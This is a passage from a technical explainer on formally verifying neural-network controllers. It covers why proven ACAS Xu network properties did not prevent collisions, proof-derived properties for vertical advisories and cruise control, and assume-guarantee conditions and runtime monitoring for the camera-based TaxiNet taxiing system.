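They also tested the controller on six virtual patients in a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables. With three meals a day, glucose never fell below the lower limit of 70, but it was above the upper limit of 180 for 6.6% of the time on average.

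## Horizontal aircraft collision avoidance: proved network properties, unsafe system

For the car and the dosing device, researchers started from a system assertion and worked out what the network had to do. For ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, researchers instead started by listing ten properties a sensible network should have, and proved most of them. Five years later, other researchers showed that an aircraft obeying the same networks can still collide.

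### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of systems for preventing mid-air collisions. It concerns two aircraft: the ownship, which carries the system, and an intruder. Once a second it gives the ownship one of five advisories:

- clear of conflict, which means that no turn is needed
- weak left or weak right, a turn of 1.5° per second
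- strong left or strong right, a turn of 3° per second

The developers had worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table took up over 2 gigabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*), which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

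Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network outputs a score for each advisory, and the software chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

The previous advisory and τ (tau), the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers picked nine values of τ between 0 and 100. Each combination has its own network, which makes 45. For two aircraft at the same altitude, τ is 0, so only five of the networks run.

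### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues built a neural solver, Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Three of them, in plain words, are:

- **Property 1.** If the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
- **Property 3.** If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost straight at the ownship, and both aircraft are fast (at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder), "clear of conflict" does not get the best score.
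- **Property 5.** If the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, ahead and to the left, and is flying in the opposite direction to the ownship, the network advises "strong right". This property applies only at low speeds, up to 400 feet per second.

Properties 1 to 4 apply to most of the networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in 5.

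Nearly all the counterexamples concern property 2, which states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when a slow intruder is far away. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that these violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. No proof connected property 2 to collisions, so the property alone could not show whether a violation mattered. The other counterexample, to property 8, confirmed a mismatch between network and table already seen in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

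This was a large advance in 2017, because earlier solvers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. To delay case splits, Reluplex let a unit temporarily break the ReLU rule, tried to repair it, and split into cases only after five repairs to the same unit. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

Even so, the checks that Reluplex finished took about ten days of computing, and property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Solvers have since become far faster. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) turns the ten properties into 186 problems and allows 116 seconds for each. The results in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) include a series of consecutive problems from this set that the fastest tool solved in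 at most 1.5 seconds each. Judging by their position in the list, these seem to be checks of property 3, which took Reluplex 11 minutes on average.

### A search backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the system's safety assertion Φ, that two aircraft that start more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart never have a near mid-air collision. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.

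Their environment model is very favourable to the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship follows every advisory at once and exactly.
- The intruder flies straight.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, between 100 and 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and up to 1,200 for the intruder.

A real system would have to cope with noisy sensors, slow responses and intruders that turn. This model leaves out those difficulties, so if a collision can still happen in it, the advisories are the cause.

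Bak and Tran searched backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small groups, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which the system would really have given the advisory that led to the collision.
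4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none are left, the system cannot reach that group of collisions. If one of them lies beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

Each group contains infinitely many states, so the third step would normally need a neural solver. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding. In their first attempt they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5°, which left a finite list of inputs, so they could run the network on every one. There were 1,267,200 groups of collisions to check.

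The rounding changes S, the software around the network, so a collision in the rounded system might not happen in the original. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each collision without rounding. Whenever the replay ended safely, they made the rounding finer and searched again. They prove that this procedure must end with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one.

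The first search found real collisions, usually in less than a minute.

### Four collisions

Bak and Tran give traces of four encounters that end in a near mid-air collision. The last column of this table was calculated from the starting positions and velocities with simple geometry and is not in their paper.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final separation with the advisories (ft) | Separation if the ownship had flown straight (ft) |
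|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | about 490 |
| Overtaking | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | about 4,260 |
| Changing altitude | 964 | 1,198 | 499 | about 56,000 when vertical separation ends |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | under 500 | about 75 |

In the overtaking encounter, the intruder comes from behind and the ownship is already clear of its path. The system then orders a right turn every second for 54 seconds, which brings the ownship back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran find this case particularly worrying because the system causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

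The same is true of the encounter with changing altitude. On a straight course, the aircraft would have passed about 4,700 feet apart, about 36 seconds before vertical separation was lost. Instead, the ownship turns right until it is flying alongside the intruder, and it is still there when vertical separation is lost.

In the crossing encounter, the aircraft were already on course for a near mid-air collision when the intruder came within range and the system ordered a right turn. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help by letting the turn begin earlier. Even at the existing range, two seconds of the same right turn followed by straight flight would have kept the aircraft about 650 feet apart, but the system continued the turn for almost a minute.

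Bak and Tran then looked for speeds at which the system is safe. With the ownship limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and a finer rounding, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. Few unmanned aircraft can reach these speeds, which are around the speed of sound. The collision in the table occurs in the original system at 964 feet per second. They couldn't prove safety by limiting the intruder's speed instead, and the search found the collision with an intruder at 390 feet per second.

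The proof at high speed has two further limits. It holds only for the rounded system, so anyone relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft's software. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could occur between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

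Random testing would have missed most of this. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each under their own ideal conditions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When altitude changed, there was about one collision in every 14 batches, and none involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second.

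A system that prevents many collisions can also do well in such simulations despite causing a few new ones, because the usual measure of success compares the number of collisions with and without the system.

### Why the proved properties did not prevent collisions

Katz and colleagues proved properties of the networks but had no bridging proof from those properties to Φ. If ψ is everything that Reluplex proved about the 45 networks, then the networks satisfy ψ, but the system that uses them violates Φ. N is therefore a counterexample to the bridging statement, so the statement could not have been proved.

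Retraining the networks to satisfy all ten properties wouldn't solve the problem either. The crossing and overtaking encounters stay outside the ranges of all ten throughout, so correcting the networks only within those ranges would leave both collisions unchanged.

There are several reasons why the properties fall so far short.

The properties cover very little of the input space. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. Property 4, about an intruder straight ahead that is flying away more slowly than the ownship, applies only when the relative heading is exactly zero. Properties 1 to 4 also apply only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and it is slower than that in all four collisions.

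Some of the properties apply too late to prevent a near mid-air collision. In the situations property 3 describes, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship less than 15 feet to the side, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory can prevent the near mid-air collision. Property 5 concerns the network for aircraft at the same altitude and applies when they are 250 to 400 feet apart, so the near mid-air collision has already happened.

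The properties also constrain the network's output only weakly. Properties 3 and 4 rule out "clear of conflict" but allow a turn in either direction, including towards the intruder. A network that always advised "weak left" could satisfy properties 1 to 4 in full, even though the ownship would fly in circles wherever the intruder was. Those four properties account for 165 of the 171 checks.

Most importantly, each property concerns a single run of a single network. In the encounter with changing altitude, the system switches among nine different networks before the collision, and the choice of network depends on earlier advisories. None of the ten properties limits how long the aircraft may turn or how often it may change the direction of its turn.

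In the slow-intruder encounter, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship shortly before the collision. Nothing unusual happens in the air at that moment, but the angle for the intruder's direction jumps from −180° to 180°, and the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the aircraft avoid collisions. They suggested combining their method with an existing proof about flight. Deriving the network properties from such a proof is one way to make those properties sufficient for collision avoidance.

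### A related system with a safety proof

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls properties like these sanity checks and proves collision avoidance itself for a simpler system, HorizontalCAS. This system is modelled on an early version of ACAS Xu and has the same five advisories, but its 40 networks are smaller, with five layers of 25 units each. The ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, so each network needs only three inputs, two for the intruder's position and one for its relative heading.

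They divided the input space into 74.1 million cells. For every cell, network and advisory, a neural solver determined whether the network could give that advisory anywhere in the cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.

Next they worked forwards from every cell the aircraft might occupy when an encounter begins, calculating every cell the aircraft could reach one second later under any advisory the solver had found possible. They repeated this step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing, each time adding the cells at the edge of sensor range, where a new intruder could appear. No cell in the final set has the aircraft closer together than 1,046 feet, and because the set is an invariant, this holds for all future time.

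This argument also uses open-loop properties. The property ψ is a long list of statements of the form "in this cell, the network gives only these advisories", and the list covers the whole input space. The calculation of reachable cells is the bridging proof. The proof also holds for retrained networks, as long as they give only the listed advisories in each cell.

The proof uses an environment model in which the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate and the intruder flies straight. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, they could no longer rule out a collision. They then trained new networks that give turn advisories more often. For these networks, the proof held with turn-rate deviations of up to 0.2° per second, but it failed when both aircraft had the same speed.

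It also failed when the measured position could be wrong by up to 5% of the distance. With that much error, many cells allow both "strong left" and "strong right", so the calculation has to include an ownship that keeps reversing its turn until the intruder arrives. These failures don't show that the system is unsafe, because the method is designed to overestimate what can happen. Bak and Tran's collisions do show this, since they occur when the original networks run.

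HorizontalCAS differs from the ACAS Xu prototype in its networks, inputs and speeds. The speeds seem to matter most. In the crossing and overtaking encounters, the intruder is eight to ten times as fast as the ownship. Bak and Tran applied their method to the original ACAS Xu networks at 200 and 185 feet per second, and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. The same networks can therefore be part of a safe system or an unsafe one, depending on the speeds that W allows.

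### Properties chosen for the closed loop

The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 solver competition, whose problems involve controllers and equations of motion, gives an idea of what better properties look like. It has nine control tasks, each with a safety certificate, a network that marks out a region of states as safe. The solver has to prove that every state in the region satisfies the safety constraint and that no step leads out of the region, which makes the region an invariant. Ladner and colleagues point out that the solver has to check the certificate over the whole bounded state space, whereas the ACAS Xu problems cover only parts of theirs.

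For ACAS Xu, the corresponding properties would be that no state in the region is a near mid-air collision, and that from every state in the region, the system's next advisory leads to another state in the region. A network that always advised "weak left" would be very unlikely to satisfy the second property.

As with any invariant, every encounter must also begin inside the region. Without this requirement, a certificate that marked no states as safe would pass both checks. Julian and Kochenderfer's method meets the requirement because it begins with every possible starting cell.

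## Vertical aircraft collision avoidance: network properties derived from a proof about flight

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that starts from an existing proof that certain actions are safe for all time and derives from it the property that a network needs. Nobody derived the ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks from a proof about flight, and the networks could satisfy most of them and still cause collisions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer applied VerSAILLE to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. When the other aircraft flew level, two networks satisfied the derived property and six did not.

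### From permitted actions to a network property

A control envelope specifies which actions a controller may take in each situation, usually more than one. An envelope for a car might permit full braking at any time but acceleration only when the gap ahead is long enough. If every sequence of permitted actions is safe, any controller that takes only permitted actions is safe, including a neural network.

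Teuber and colleagues use envelopes proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Its formulas contain small programs, which can choose freely among options, follow a differential equation for a while, and repeat. The formula [α]Q means that Q holds after every possible run of the program α. A typical safety theorem has this form:

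safe start → [(choose a permitted action; move)*] no collision

The star stands for any number of repetitions, so the theorem has no time limit. People prove such theorems with an invariant in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover.

An existing technique, ModelPlex, then turns the envelope into a formula, permitted(x, a), that holds only if the envelope allows action a in state x. The network property ψ follows directly:

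for every state x: if x is in the invariant, then permitted(x, N(x))

The bridging proof is now short. The system starts in the invariant, where the network takes only permitted actions. The envelope's own proof shows that these actions keep the system in the invariant, where there is no collision. So the system never reaches a state in which the network might take an action that isn't permitted.

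### One car following another

The paper's running example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the car in front. The front car drives at constant speed. The network receives the gap p and the rate v at which the gap changes, which is negative when the cars are getting closer. It outputs a, the rate at which v changes. In the formulas below, a positive a means braking. The value of a must lie between −100 and 100, and the network outputs a new value at least every 0.1 seconds. Φ is the property that p always stays above zero.

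The invariant is p > 0 and v² ≤ 200p. At full braking, a car needs a distance of v²/200 to stop closing in, so the invariant means that the car still has room to stop. The envelope permits three kinds of action:

- full braking, a = 100, in any state
- coasting, a = 0, if 200(p + 0.1v) > v²
- any other a within the limits, if 200(p + 0.1v + 0.005a) > (v + 0.1a)²

Both inequalities require the car to still have room to stop 0.1 seconds later. The third option adds a condition for hard braking. If the car stops closing in partway through the 0.1 seconds, the gap is smallest at that moment and must be above zero.

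Suppose the gap is 5 and v is −25. The car needs 625/200 = 3.125 to stop, so it is in the invariant. If it coasts for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and the car still needs 3.125, so even full braking would come too late. The envelope therefore excludes coasting. Solving the inequality for a shows that the network must brake at more than about 21.6. On the edge of the invariant, where v² = 200p and the cars are getting closer, the envelope allows only full braking.

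Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 units for this task by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards in a simulation. It made unsafe decisions for about 3% of its inputs. The simulated car crashed from one of these inputs, which was close to the state just described. They retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs in states where it had gone wrong. The retrained network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where they suggest a backup controller should brake.

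As with the dosing device, ψ doesn't require the network to be useful, and a network that always braked fully would satisfy ψ. The numbers are only illustrative, since braking at 100 is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if distances are in metres.

### Splitting a nonlinear property into linear queries

The crosswind car and the dosing device had linear network properties, which ordinary neural network solvers can check. The property for cruise control contains v², a² and the product of v and a, which most neural network solvers cannot handle. General-purpose solvers for polynomial arithmetic cannot handle the network. Teuber and colleagues tried six of these general-purpose solvers on the cruise-control network, and none gave an answer within 12 hours.

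Their alternative is a procedure named Mosaic, which they built into a tool called N³V. It works in four steps:

1. Add straight-line approximations of every curved constraint. For example, p ≥ v²/200 certainly holds for v from 0 to 50 if p is at least 12.5, and for v from 50 to 100 if p is at least 50.
2. Cut the input space into pieces that don't overlap, like tiles. Each piece has linear boundaries and its own list of outputs that might be unsafe.
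3. Give each piece to a linear neural solver, which finds every region of inputs where the network might violate the property.
4. Check each of these regions against the original curved constraints, and discard the false alarms.

False alarms arise because the approximations are conservative. At a speed of 40, the gap must be at least 8, but the approximation above requires 12.5, so a gap of 10 raises a false alarm.

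The last step is feasible because the solver returns regions in which every ReLU unit is fixed as active or inactive. Inside such a region, the network is a single linear formula. N³V substitutes this formula for the output, so the only unknowns left are the network's inputs. The car's network has two inputs, few enough for a solver for polynomial arithmetic to handle. In one run on the original cruise-control network, this step discarded 1,889 regions.

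Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, over bounded ranges. In these cases, it reports a violation exactly when one exists.

The second step also reduces the number of queries. The property's logical structure allows many combinations of constraints, and a naive method would treat each one separately. One of the aircraft properties has up to 39 trillion combinations, which Mosaic reduces to about 19,000 queries.

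### Proofs with and without a time limit

Teuber and colleagues compared N³V with four tools that analyze the network and the car's motion together for a limited time. They gave those tools only 0.009% of the states that N³V had covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, while JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR were inconclusive in every configuration tried. N³V took 124 seconds for the retrained network, and its safety result holds for unlimited driving time.

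However, the 124 seconds don't include the work people had already done to find and prove the envelope and invariant that N³V started with. A time-bounded tool needs neither, so engineers can use one on a system with no known invariant.

Teuber and colleagues also tried to use NNV to prove that no single step leads out of the invariant, which would have removed the time limit. Because NNV doesn't support curved boundaries, they had to replace the invariant with a smaller, straight-edged region. With one choice of settings, the retrained network then passed NNV's check for gaps between 2 and 3, but the original network, which was known to be unsafe, also passed. The smaller region left out the states near the edge of the invariant, where the car has the least room for error.

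N³V checked the cruise-control network only for gaps up to 100 and for v between −200 and 200, so the theorem covers only runs that stay within those ranges. A run can last any length of time, but if the car falls more than 100 behind, the theorem no longer applies.

A third experiment, with a simulated Zeppelin in gusty wind, shows that a long test can miss unsafe behavior. The trained network flew for 30,000 steps without hitting an obstacle, but N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions are dangerous only after particular sequences of gusts, which the simulation's random wind almost never produced.

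### Safe regions for climb and descent advisories

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing for large aircraft, gives pilots vertical advisories such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". For this system, a near mid-air collision means two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The envelope comes from *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), which defines a safe region for each advisory, the set of situations in which a pilot can follow that advisory forever without a near mid-air collision. The construction uses the weakest response that still obeys the advisory. For a first advisory to climb, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches the required climb rate, then holds that rate. Any stronger response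 takes the aircraft higher, so an intruder is safe if, at every moment, it is more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this weakest path.

If two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and the system advises the ownship to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), the ownship reaches that rate after about 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It is 100 feet above the intruder after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are still more than 500 feet apart horizontally then.

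Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that if the system issues only advisories whose safe region contains the current situation, a near mid-air collision never occurs, however often the advisory changes. The proof's invariant is essentially that the current advisory is still safe. They had developed these safe regions to examine the real ACAS X, whose lookup table has over 29 million regions, and they found situations in which its advice conflicted with their theorem.

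### Two networks inside the envelope and six outside

Teuber and colleagues tested networks that Julian and others had trained for vertical advisories. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLU units and chooses among nine advisories, and the previous advisory determines which network runs. The test covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near mid-air collision. The ownship's vertical speed was at most 100 feet per second.

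| Previous advisory | Result | Run time (hours) | Regions with violations | Hours to first violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
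| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The run times for the unsafe networks are long because the verification finds every violation instead of stopping at the first. The number of regions is a poor measure of danger, since a region can be large or tiny. Developers can still use the full list to retrain a network or to decide when a backup should take over.

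Proving the network for "do not climb" safe required the exact check in Mosaic's fourth step, because the linear approximations alone left false alarms.

In one of the violations, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute when the network reverses the advice and orders a descent at the same rate. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. To see why such a reversal is dangerous, suppose the ownship is climbing at 25 feet per second and the intruder is 60 feet below it, six seconds away. If the ownship keeps climbing, it will be 210 feet above the intruder when they meet. If it reverses at a third of gravity, the acceleration used in the model for this advisory, it first rises another 29 feet, then descends, and after six seconds is only about 27 feet above the intruder.

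The invariant makes these mistakes look worse, because it means that the old advisory was still safe when the network replaced it. Teuber and colleagues give an example for each of the six unsafe networks, and in five of them the network reverses direction. (The caption of the other has the network repeating its previous advisory. That can't violate the envelope from a state in the invariant, so the caption may be a misprint.)

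A violation of ψ does not always lead to a collision, because the envelope requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, while a real system could correct a bad advisory a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues also constructed a more permissive envelope that allows for such corrections, but Teuber and colleagues used the stricter one.

The two "safe" results do not show that the whole system is safe. If the "do not climb" network orders a descent, another network takes over, which is unsafe. The check also leaves out "clear of conflict", so it cannot detect a network that fails to warn the pilot, and it doesn't cover new advisories in the last six seconds. Teuber and colleagues also ran a non-exhaustive search of cases where the intruder was climbing or descending, and found violations even for the two networks in the table's first rows.

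### What the envelope assumes

The guarantee also depends on the environment model in Jeannin and colleagues' first theorem, which is favourable to the system in several ways.

The proof assumes perfect sensors, as the dosing proof does. A larger safety zone could allow for some sensor error. If the measured height difference could be wrong by 50 feet, the ownship in the level-flight example would need to climb 150 feet instead of 100, which takes about 7.6 seconds instead of 5.6. The network would then have to pass a stricter check.

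The model assumes that the pilot obeys immediately and accelerates at least as hard as the advisory requires. The ACAS X specification allows a pilot five seconds to react to an initial advisory and three seconds to react to a strengthened one. With a five-second delay, the level-flight example needs 10.6 seconds. Jeannin and colleagues include delays in a later model, but the network results do not use it.

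The intruder flies straight towards the ownship, with a constant closing speed and a constant vertical speed. There is only one of it.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) drop the assumption of straight flight. They treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre, even in ways that make a collision more likely, and prove that the ownship can still avoid one. The ownship must be able to out-accelerate the intruder, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. These theorems are harder to use for checking a network because they show only that the ownship's pilot has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whereas the earlier theorem shows that every way of obeying a permitted advisory avoids one. A network that only issues advisories would have to rely on the pilot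 to choose the right manoeuvre.

The proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, an assumption that Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) examine in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*.

### Joining the two halves

KeYmaera X checked the proof about flight, and N³V checked the networks. Teuber and colleagues joined the results with a theorem proved on paper. They show that the logic can describe any network in a very broad class as a program that behaves identically. If a sound solver finds no violation of ψ, this program can replace the envelope in the safety theorem and the theorem will still hold.

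The theorem is general, so nobody has to prove it again for each network. But someone still has to check that both tools use the same property, and the cruise-control example shows how easily a mismatch could arise. In the main text's equations of motion, a negative a means braking, but the formula there for permitted actions always allows a = B, the largest positive value. Together, these would let the car accelerate towards the one in front at any distance. The formulas in the appendix are consistent if braking is positive, so the problem is probably only in the presentation.

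Daggitt, Teuber and colleagues have since mechanised this step with Vehicle. The network properties for their car in a crosswind and their dosing device are linear, so those examples do not test the step on nonlinear properties like the ones here.

Another gap lies within the proof about flight, where Jeannin and colleagues describe each safe region in two ways. The first description refers to every future moment, which suits a proof but not a neural solver. The second is an explicit list of inequalities that a solver can use. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) treats the change between descriptions as a separate proof step and carries the safety theorem over from the first to the second.

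## Camera-guided taxiing: conditions on what the network reports

TaxiNet takes a camera image as input, whereas the networks in the previous cases take a few numbers, such as distances, speeds or temperatures. It is part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

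Each image has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. A useful property of the network might be that for every image taken 5 metres to the right of the centreline, the estimate lies between 4 and 6 metres. Stating this property for a neural solver would require specifying which lists of 216,000 numbers are such images. Nobody can do this, because the same spot looks different in rain, at dusk or with fresh skid marks on the tarmac.

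### Leaving out the camera and the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid describing images altogether. They treat the camera and the network as one component, which turns the aircraft's true position and heading into an estimate, and they work out which estimates keep the aircraft safe. Call this component P. The camera is now part of P, so W describes only how the aircraft moves, and the argument becomes:

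ψ(P), and for every f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here f is any component that produces estimates, and ψ compares those estimates with the true values and does not involve pixels. The two system assertions are that the aircraft is never more than 8 metres from the centreline and never turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

This kind of argument is called assume-guarantee reasoning, because one part of the system guarantees safety if an assumption about the rest holds. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the assumption automatically from the controller and the model of the aircraft. They prove that it is the weakest one possible, so any f that keeps the modelled aircraft safe must satisfy ψ. The ten ACAS Xu properties were too weak to ensure safety, and the envelope for climb advisories was stricter than safety required. A weakest assumption avoids both problems, as long as the model is right.

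### Three positions and nine estimates

The computation needs a finite model, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into bands. Their smallest model has three, with a centre band that reaches 2.7 metres to either side of the line. The heading can be left, straight or right, where "straight" allows almost 12 degrees either way. That gives nine possible estimates, which the controller turns into three commands:

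- **Turn left** if the aircraft seems to be in the right band and heading straight or right, or in the centre and heading right.
- **Turn right** in the mirror-image cases.
- **Go straight** if it seems to be in the centre and heading straight, or in an outer band and heading back towards the line.

When an aircraft that is heading straight turns, it moves one band over and ends up at an angle. If it then goes straight, it moves another band in the same direction. If it turns back, it straightens out within its band. The model has two kinds of error. The aircraft can leave the taxiway by moving outwards from an outer band, or it can exceed 35 degrees by turning further in the direction it already points.

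Suppose the aircraft is in the right band and heading right. Going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning right takes it past 35 degrees, so only a left turn is safe. Three estimates produce a left turn: the correct one, "right band, heading straight", and "centre, heading right". The condition allows these three estimates and forbids the other six.

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Allowed estimates | How often TaxiNet gives a forbidden one |
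|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | all | 9 of 9 | never |
| Centre, heading left | straight, right | 6 of 9 | 0.2% |
| Centre, heading right | straight, left | 6 of 9 | 10% |
| Left band, straight | straight, right | 6 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Right band, straight | straight, left | 6 of 9 | 12% |
| Left band, heading left | right | 3 of 9 | 3% |
| Right band, heading right | left | 3 of 9 | 26% |

The algorithm traces each error back through the aircraft's movement and the controller's command, which the network can't influence once it has given its estimate, and forbids the estimate that came before them. With 101 bands, the version of the condition that refers only to estimates has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and aircraft together. The computation took 82 seconds.

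The condition allows 39 of the 63 combinations in the table, although only 7 of them are correct. It allows large errors in places where they do no harm, whereas the crosswind car's proof used the same limit on sensor error wherever the car was.

The last column, which is not in the paper, is calculated from the paper's error rates for TaxiNet, assuming that errors in position and heading are independent, as they are in the paper's own model. The rates come from 11,108 images that Boeing supplied. The bridging proof is sound, but TaxiNet does not satisfy the condition ψ(P) at these rates, especially on the right side of the taxiway.

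### A network that ignores the camera

A network that always reported "centre, straight" would satisfy ψ as a condition on whole runs. The modelled aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and nothing in the model pushes it off course, so it would go straight forever. Like the dosing device that gives no drug, this network exposes a gap in the specification, but here the gap is in W. It leaves out the fact that a real aircraft drifts in a crosswind and that its wheels never point perfectly straight.

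The model also misses some drift because of the bands. An aircraft pointing 11 degrees to the right counts as heading straight, so in the model it stays in its band. At a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, a real aircraft would move sideways by almost a metre every second.

Applying the table to single images gives a stricter test. The rule for "right band, heading right" covers every image taken in that state, even if the aircraft would not have reached that state by following the network. A network that always reports "centre, straight" breaks this rule and the matching rule for "left band, heading left". Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that if a camera and network satisfy all the single-image rules, they also satisfy the condition on whole runs.

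### The condition as a training requirement

Developers can use the single-image rules to test and train the network. For a test, they need only an image and a record of where the aircraft was when the camera took it. Training usually penalizes every departure from the truth, but with these rules it could accept any harmless estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this freedom might produce a better network, though they leave the experiment to future work. Their industrial partner was already using the rules to help write requirements for the network.

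Even if a network passes on every test image, the evidence that it follows the rules remains inductive.

### The condition as a monitor

In operation, the system has no record of the true position to compare with an estimate, so Păsăreanu and colleagues compute another version of the condition that refers only to the sequence of estimates. A small program can monitor the network's output and stop the aircraft as soon as an estimate violates this condition.

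The monitor works by adding up the aircraft's commands to track its state. It can do this because the starting position is known and, in the model, each estimate determines a command, which determines the next state. After a right turn from the centre, the modelled aircraft must be in the right band and heading right, so the monitor accepts only estimates that lead to a left turn.

The monitor catches estimates that are dangerous in the model, which is different from catching wrong ones:

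- The aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, but the network reports the left band. The monitor allows this wrong estimate, because a right turn from the centre is safe.
- A gust pushes the aircraft to the right edge while the network keeps reporting "centre, straight". According to the commands, the aircraft is still in the centre, so the monitor doesn't intervene.
- The aircraft responds sluggishly to a right turn and stays in the centre, heading straight. The network reports this correctly, and the monitor stops the aircraft because the report doesn't fit the model.

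A more realistic model would let the same command lead to several positions. The monitor would then have to forbid every estimate that is dangerous in any of those positions, which might leave no acceptable estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a condition on estimates alone can be impossible to satisfy.

They used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in models of this kind, to confirm that the monitored aircraft never violates either assertion in the model. They also calculated that, for both networks they compared, the probability of the monitor stopping the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network. With the error rates behind the table, the monitor would stop the aircraft by its second decision about 8% of the time. In slides for a talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous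 Systems*, Pasareanu acknowledges that stopping is safe but keeps the system from doing its job. It's also an option only for vehicles that can safely stop.

### Perception contracts

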